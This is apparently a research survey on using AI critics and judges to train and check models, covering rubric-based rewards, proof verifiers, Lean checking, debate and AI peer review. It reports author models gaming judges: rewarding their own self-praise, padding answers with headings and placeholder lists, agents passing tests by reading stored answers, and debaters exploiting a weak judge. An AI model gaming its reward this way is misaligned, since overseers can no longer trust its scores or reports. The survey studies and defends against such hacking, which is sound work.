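Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. When a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces the feature, so the author model produces it more often and soon receives the judge's bonus for it. Developers who check a judge only for absurd preferences may miss the ones the author model learns to satisfy first.

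Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, except with the format bias, probably because the format was hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Hacking also damaged the model's abilities. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A second AI judge might not have detected the damage. After training on instructions, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5.

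### How a second judge reveals the gap

Yang and colleagues looked for hacking in ordinary rubric training, with no planted bias. The *proxy judge*, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward. The *gold judge*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a stronger model from another developer and had no influence on training. It cost about 20 times as much, so it graded answers only every 20 steps, on questions from separate benchmarks.

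On medical questions, the two scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Rewards on the training tasks stayed high, averaging 98.0% for medicine and 94.8% for science late in training.

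The size of the gap is weak evidence by itself because one judge may be more lenient, but a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises. The gold judge's errors might still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues also examined individual criteria and answers. Almost all of the proxy judge's errors gave credit that the gold judge did not give. Answers from late in training consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists, and all of those on science questions reached the maximum length. These signs all point to hacking, although people did not grade the answers.

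### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well-organized", then raises the reward only at steps that keep that criterion.

The mathematics shows what the random removal does. For each criterion, let *δ*<sub>*k*</sub> be the answer's mark minus the average mark in its group. The answer's total lead is *u* = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*δ*<sub>*k*</sub>. If training drops each criterion with probability *f*, then

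- the average lead is (1 − *f*)*u*, and
- its variance is *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>2</sup>*δ*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>2</sup>.

The factor 1 − *f* applies to every answer and disappears when the training method rescales the scores. The variance differs between answers. Suppose that one answer leads by 0.9 on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of nine equally weighted criteria. Both lead by 0.9 in total, but with half the criteria dropped, the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the second's only 0.15. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from improvements on many criteria than from a trick that raises the score on only one. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

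For an author model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were as follows:

| | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gold score at any point | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Average training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The peaks with and without dropout were close, so developers who can run a gold judge would get much of the benefit by keeping the checkpoint with the highest gold score. Dropout is more useful when they cannot check the gold score often or want to keep training. Each setting had only one run, and the gains were smaller or absent for some smaller models.

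On medical questions, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria did at least as well as dropping none, while dropping 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because too few criteria remained to describe a good answer. Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and training drops each criterion independently half the time, all three copies disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the gold score further on both tasks and at every model size.

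Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late gold score on medical questions to 27.0, compared with 28.2 without any remedy. One plausible reason is that the author model was already learning to exploit those criteria.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Another remedy is to look for loopholes before the author model does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had a language model attack each rubric and another repair it:

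1. The attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse.
3. The repairer revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also catches the wrong continent.

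The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Accuracy at picking the better answer was 70.1% with rubrics written in one go, 77.1% with repaired rubrics, and 74.0% with the best competing method. It was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a bad answer. A concrete counterexample therefore seems more useful than a general description of what might go wrong, which is also true of critiques meant for people. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain did not come from adding more and more criteria.

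The repaired rubrics also worked better as rewards. Across three author models and five measures, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. On one benchmark, training with them raised the smallest model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. For Qwen3-4B, they beat the best competing method on the same measure by only 0.3 points.

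These results are only indirect evidence of less hacking. The advantage remained after adjusting for length and style, which author models often exploit. But GPT-4.1-mini gave the training rewards and GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, so the two may miss the same flaws. Tracking a gold judge's scores throughout training, as the Rubric Dropout study did, would be a better test.

### Updating the evaluator during training

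A rubric that resists every attack at the start of training may fail later, because the author model will be writing different answers by then. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revised the whole scoring system during training. Every five steps, a designer model read recent answers and their scoring records, looked for failures, and proposed several repairs. EvoRS then scored the same answers with the current version and each proposed one, and adopted a repair only if the new version fixed the failure without distorting the scores of sound answers.

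The repairs could change how the system scored an answer as well as what it looked for. For example, if a rubric gains a criterion about evidence, an answer full of unsupported statistics may still score high because that criterion is only one of many. A penalty for made-up figures can lower the score more.

In the table, quality is the average score from three AI judges, and the hacking rate is the share of answers showing hacking patterns the researchers defined in advance.

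| Scoring during training | Writing: quality | Writing: hacking | Roleplay: quality | Roleplay: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria drawn from comparing answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
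| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

On writing tasks, EvoRS improved quality by only half a point more than the best alternative, but it was the only method that reduced hacking. On roleplay tasks, it was the only method that improved the model.

Li and colleagues then started a new run with EvoRS's final scoring system and kept it fixed throughout. Roleplay quality reached only 60.6, so the gain depended on changing the scoring as the author model changed. When they restricted the updates to the criteria, quality reached 61.2, so changes to the scoring method also mattered.

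### DeepSeek's loop for mathematical proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 applies a similar idea to proofs, with a trained verifier as the judge. Shao and colleagues rewarded the proof writer with the verifier's grades and the bonus for honest self-assessment described earlier. As the proof writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, so it could earn high grades for flawed proofs. Shao and colleagues used many analyses and meta-verification to label those proofs automatically, then trained the next verifier on them and used it to grade the next proof writer.

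The automatic labelling developed from hand grading. The researchers had run several analyses of each proof to point the experts to possible errors, and found that they could automate most of the remaining work.

The loop relies on a slow judgment being more reliable than a quick one. If a single analysis catches a subtle flaw 20% of the time, then at least one of 16 independent analyses would catch it 97% of the time. The extra computation turns an error that the verifier usually misses into a training example, and the next verifier can learn from it to catch the error in one pass.

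The loop cannot correct errors that every analysis misses, so some outside grading is still necessary. Experts graded the system's best work, and with heavy search it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, its single attempts beat those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas. That comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading, and the system's proof writer had been trained to score well with earlier versions of that verifier. Shao and colleagues report no run with a frozen verifier, so it is unclear how much the loop contributed.

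### Whether a weaker critic can train a stronger author model

Developers will eventually want to train author models that are better than any critic they have. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a critic weaker than the author model can still help, because it only needs to propose a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case.

The first experiment involved no training. A model with 14 billion parameters answered a question, a related model with 3.8 billion criticized the answer, and the larger model revised its answer. On a test of following instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

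Some of the gain on instruction-following tasks probably came from having a second try. With 16 attempts at each task, the larger model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and on 90.8% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had made an answer worse, the figure was still 88.0%. On science questions, harmful critiques removed the benefit, so the content of the critique seems to matter more there.

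For training, Jin and colleagues kept only critiques that led to a correct revision and passed a relevance check. They then trained the stronger model to respond without the critique as it would have with it. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions, with different, smaller models, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell back to 39.3%. The science test had only 121 questions, and the highest of ten results tends to overstate the true accuracy.

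Using the filter requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. The experiment therefore shows that a weak critic can be useful when an answer key or a test can be used to identify which of its suggestions worked. It doesn't show that the critic can guide work that nobody can check, which is the harder problem the method is meant to address.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports a failure when a critic smaller than the writer had to supply the verdict itself. The writer imitated another model's reasoning, and the critic learned to tell the imitations from the originals. Within a few hundred training steps, the smaller critic was relying on superficial clues. It scored well on new examples but gave the writer nothing useful to learn from, so Wang switched to a critic at least as large as the writer. Wang gives no figures for this failure, and the paper promotes a data service based on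 the method.

Even the larger critic may have encouraged overoptimization. An independent AI judge estimated the probability that each piece of reasoning was genuine. Its estimates averaged 0.66 for real examples and 0.82 for imitations that the critic had picked as the best of four. The imitations probably scored higher because they exaggerated the features that the judge uses to identify genuine reasoning.

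The two studies are compatible, though the comparison is loose because TraceForge's critic judged whether reasoning looked authentic, not whether it contained errors. The main difference is that Jin and colleagues used correct answers to filter their critic's suggestions, while TraceForge used its critic's judgment as the training signal. A weaker critic seems safer as a source of suggestions than as the only source of reward.

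### What to watch and check during training

The training reward rises during overoptimization, so developers can find better warning signs in the answers themselves. In the Rubric Dropout study, answers late in training became less varied and settled into templates. Li and colleagues also watched for clustered scores, because a judge that gives every answer nearly the same score no longer helps the author model improve.

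Comparing early and late answers makes a gradual change easier to see. Wang and colleagues built an agent that read only the prompts, rubrics, answers and scores from a training run and searched for the point where a shortcut appeared. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of where the hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

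Simple software errors can also produce false progress. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model rewrote prompts and an AI judge scored the results. No model weights changed, but optimizing for higher scores still led to similar loopholes. In one case, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference ratings, so the system kept the broken prompt as an improvement. In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, although their true success rate was 68%.

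A developer training on a critic's scores could guard against most of these problems with a few checks:

- Grade a fixed set of new prompts at regular intervals with a stronger judge from another model family, and keep the model from before that judge's score begins to fall.
- Have experts or hidden tests check a sample of highly rated answers. The people should not see the critic's comments, and they should have enough time to look beyond the first few obvious tests.
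- Record how often the training judge accepts a criterion that the stronger judge rejects, and read the answers where this happens most.
- Include a few tasks that no honest model can pass, as Wahi recommends, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.
- Treat a missing or unreadable verdict as an error, never as a default score.
- Before release, use a reviewer that took no part in the training, because the author model may have learned the training critic's weaknesses.

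## Checking proofs and arguments

Mathematics is a good subject for testing a critic because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, and software can check a proof line by line. For ordinary arguments, which have neither advantage, researchers have mostly studied debate.

### Errors in university-level proofs

Kong and colleagues tested general-purpose models as verifiers on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with PhD-level training had judged each proof and located the fatal error in every invalid one. They read each proof to the end, because model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip before the fatal error.

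The researchers scored each review twice, first on the verdict alone and then on whether the explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Another model compared the explanations with the experts' analysis, and its judgments matched people's 96.7% of the time.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
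| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave a faulty or incomplete explanation for about a quarter of the flawed proofs it correctly rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 approved most of the flawed proofs, but its reasons for rejecting the others were usually sound.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. Two-thirds of these contained a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 22% had a structural error, such as an incomplete argument. Yet only 2 of the 94 failed proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote had structural errors, so a model that rarely makes a type of mistake may still overlook it in proofs it didn't write. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions or unimportant choices of notation as real errors.

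On the 31 doctoral-level problems used in both the writing and the checking tests, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). The correlation between proof writing and overall checking ability was only 0.21, partly because some models that wrote good proofs also rejected many valid ones.

These percentages don't apply to everyday proofs. Kong and colleagues removed the obvious cases by keeping only proofs on which a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated checks, so the verifiers would probably do better on an ordinary mix. Newer models have also replaced those in the table.

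### Counterexamples in published mathematics

A critic's report is much easier to check when it includes a counterexample to the theorem. If a lemma is supposed to hold for every whole number but fails for *n* = 2, a reader can confirm the failure without following the proof.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, described a large search of this kind in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded its severity.

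| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The rates of major error correspond to 39 of the earlier papers and 2 of the recent ones. If the true rate had stayed at 5.95%, a random sample of 137 papers would include two or fewer with major errors only about 1% of the time. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain because, with only two cases, the recent rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

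Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also offers a more worrying explanation, that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-written argument. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in the later period. The search method gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole fall, since a counterexample disproves a theorem however convincing its proof is. Comparing papers that do and don't disclose AI use, with experts checking a sample of each, would help separate the two explanations.

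The search also can't detect a broken proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists, and it can miss false theorems whose counterexamples are very hard to construct. The 60.58% of recent papers in which it found no counterexample may therefore still contain serious mistakes.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports a smaller trial that also covered errors in proofs. Castillo-Ramirez had AI models check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The models flagged a mistake in five papers, and he checked these himself and confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed part of the objects involved, although the theorem still seemed to hold, according to the model. His co-author had found the same problem a few months earlier.

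Five correct flags out of five is encouraging, but a critic whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get this result about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez chose the papers by interest, and he doesn't know how many mistakes the models missed. He mainly argues that the method saves effort, because checking a specific objection can take minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

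### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 problems. This gave mathematicians far more to check than they could quickly read. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the problems were solved in full and another 27% in special cases.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single wrong sign can therefore invalidate results in several papers when a model builds on its own earlier work. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier research. These counts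 are a minimum because they include only errors found within four days.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal version "could have issues".

Checking correctness is also only part of a reader's work. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say in *oai-math-revised* that the manuscripts can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, and they started a community project to rewrite the manuscripts. Training a critic only to find errors would not teach it to report either problem.

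### What a formal proof checker settles

An author using Lean writes a theorem's statement and its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results already proved. This is a much stronger check than a critique, because a critic can overlook a missing step.

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement says what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

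for all *a*, *b*, *c*, *n* in ℕ, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

The statement is false, though it looks right, because in Lean the natural numbers ℕ include 0. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempted proof.

Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong statement will compile. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true. A reader would see a successful check of a theorem that applies to no numbers.

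Reading a statement can be a large job. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, many of which are not yet in Lean's standard library, where human experts check the contents. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, so no proof would have compiled. However, this reasoning does not rule out mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove.

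In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with formal code in Lean, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main result. Xena sees no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but by mid-November nobody had done them systematically.

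Someone also has to run the code to check a formal proof. Anthropic's formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. The Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which can let it accept an invalid proof.

How often mathematicians should use formal checking depends on its cost, which is falling. Castillo-Ramirez considers it too slow and expensive for every paper, and more than most papers need. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, counters that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. AI critics and formal checking work well together. A critic can search a draft for counterexamples before anyone spends effort formalizing it, then compare the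 formal statement with the one in the paper. The paper's author is well placed to make the final comparison, because they know what they meant the theorem to state.

### Debate as critique with replies

Most arguments can't be written in Lean. A claim about history, policy or the design of an experiment depends on evidence and judgment, so a person has to weigh the critic's objections. In a debate, that person also sees the author model's reply to each objection. The two models respond to each other, and a judge decides which model is right. In some versions, the models start with opposing answers and criticize each other's.

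A reply can expose a false critique by giving the judge something small to check. Suppose a critic claims that `/safedir/../etc/passwd` gets past the `/safedir` function. The author can reply that `abspath()` turns this path into `/etc/passwd`, which the function refuses. The judge can then settle the dispute by running that one line, without understanding the whole program.

Irving and colleagues' formula for criticism can be extended in the same way. If *z* is the author's reply to criticism *y*, an acceptable answer *x* is one for which

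∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*)

In words, the author has a good reply to every possible objection. Replies can be misleading too, so the critic may need another turn. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that making false claims will become a losing strategy because the opponent can point them out. This works only if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it.

### What the debate experiments found

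Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. In those experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A real assistant is rarely wrong that often, so the comparison may overstate debate's advantage.

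In early studies, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, because they could quote the decisive lines. The gains were smaller or absent when the judge could see the same material. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, which a critic could also do without a debate.

Elasky and colleagues removed both complications. Their judges saw the whole problem and answer, the author model chose its own answer, and the critic could agree with it. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

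| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. This pattern is valuable for training because accepting a flawed answer reinforces the flaw. The Gemini judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for the debating model, so a judge can benefit from criticism of work that it usually couldn't produce.

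Almost all of this gain came from the critic's opening statement, which seems to weaken the case for replies. But the critics in this study could agree with a correct answer, so they had little reason to invent flaws, and judges could test many claims about code or puzzles themselves. Replies should matter more when a critic gains from misleading the judge, as it might during training, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

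*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debates made people's judgments more accurate, though still unreliable. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose to 57.6%, only 7.6 points above chance. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

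Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the group methods significantly helped AI judges. Discussion among similar judges was risky because minorities that were right switched to the majority's view more often than minorities that were wrong. In diverse groups, the wrong minorities switched more often. The effect of debate on single AI judges varied by model. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

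The same study's review of recent work describes mixed results from training models through debate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters using a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

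### Errors that neither side can locate

Debate depends on the critic being able to point to the flaw in an argument. The critic can't do this when the argument is obfuscated, because the flaw is hidden among very many plausible steps.

Suppose an author model claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible divisors into a million ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no divisor. A fast test shows the critic that the number is not prime, so at least one assertion must be false, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. If neither side can factor the number and only one range contains a divisor, the critic has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right range. The critic can still win here by showing the judge the fast test. The problem is harder when the critic has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but has no short proof that it is.

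The author of a valid million-step argument could also say that nobody has found a wrong step. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic can't locate an error, dishonest authors can win by writing at length, but if the judge rejects them all, honest authors lose whenever the truth takes many steps to establish.

Where formal checking applies, a computer examines every step, so nobody has to guess where to look for flaws. But someone must be able to express the claim and its evidence formally, which rules out most arguments about the real world.

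Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It is designed so that an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. This guarantee assumes that the honest debater can carry out the reasoning behind the correct answer and that the judge can check any single step. It doesn't cover an honest debater who knows the conclusion but can't reconstruct the reasoning.

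In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which is aimed directly at obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one. It gives a probability for each, and the prover must choose one whose probability it considers wrong and argue about that claim next. Suppose there are 100 independent steps, and the estimator can say only that each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is

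0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%

so the judge has reason to doubt the conclusion, even though every step looks sound.

The method's guarantee holds only when the honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities assigned to its steps. If the estimator had given each step 99.9%, the conclusion would have come out at about 90%. Few judges could tell 99% from 99.9% on a single step, but that difference determines the outcome. A true claim may therefore still lose if its only known proof is long and sensitive to such changes.

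Another approach is to train author models to write arguments that are easier to check. Elasky and colleagues describe 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model learned to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. This would help people only if the arguments that are easy for the small verifier to check are also easy for people to check. The training also rewards clarity more directly than truth, so a model could still write a clear argument for a false conclusion.

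## Reviewing research papers

Researchers have judged AI reviews of papers by asking readers which review they prefer, checking whether a review's criticisms are true, and counting how many known flaws it finds. A review can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a clear and accurate review of a drug trial is of little use to an editor if it misses that the doctors chose which patients got the drug.

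### Which review readers prefer

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison for AI. Its papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review faculty drafts before journal submission. The AI was therefore compared with people who work under better conditions than ordinary, unpaid referees. The collection held 124 submissions and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

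Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper at its highest reasoning setting, under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymized manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, and had no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for an AI and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, compared the AI and human reviews of each paper, first overall and then in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times, so a review could not win just because it came first.

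*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, given only the reviews, ranked the AI review higher in every pair. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a later check, when GPT-5.5 also had the manuscript, it still ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each pair, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

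An AI judge may prefer AI reviews for their style or length. To test this, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and separately compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests, so style and length can't explain the whole result. The judge and the reviewing model might still favor the same content, such as a comment on every part of the paper. The editors' choices are better evidence on that point, but their 30 judgments cover only ten papers.

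*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other objections. The papers were almost all quantitative, the editors may not have known the papers' fields, and a language model generated the dimensions of comparison, which were not checked against dimensions chosen by people. The last objection affects the scores for separate areas more than the overall ranking. Erz himself believes language models review papers very well and uses them on his own drafts.

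King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers by following the reviews, or what would happen to science if journals switched to AI reviewing. The papers in their study were real drafts without a list of known errors, so they couldn't measure what share of the serious flaws either kind of reviewer found. The rapidPeer reviewers advise authors rather than help editors decide what to publish. Turner thinks that decision should remain with an accountable person.

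The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, which gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review phase one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

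Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors (0.22). 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

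Respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from an AI, so the survey is weaker evidence of preference than a blind comparison would be. They preferred the AI reviews on most criteria but also found more mistakes in them, which shows why preference and accuracy should be measured separately.

King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written, and scored those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results can be right, because editors can rate a review highly even if it makes a narrower range of points.

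Byrnes called Google's paper checker, Deep Review, "impressive, flawed, and historic" in *A review of Google's AI paper checker* (October 2026). This is one outside critic's overall opinion, and it doesn't measure how often the tool misses flaws or makes false critiques.

### Whether the criticisms are true

King and Worthington checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of human reviews and cited no fabricated sources. This kind of check can catch a false claim that a paper lacks a control group, but it is less able to settle whether a sample is too small by the field's standards.

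Subject experts judged slightly older models less favourably. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged first whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, or more than four hours on each.

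| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

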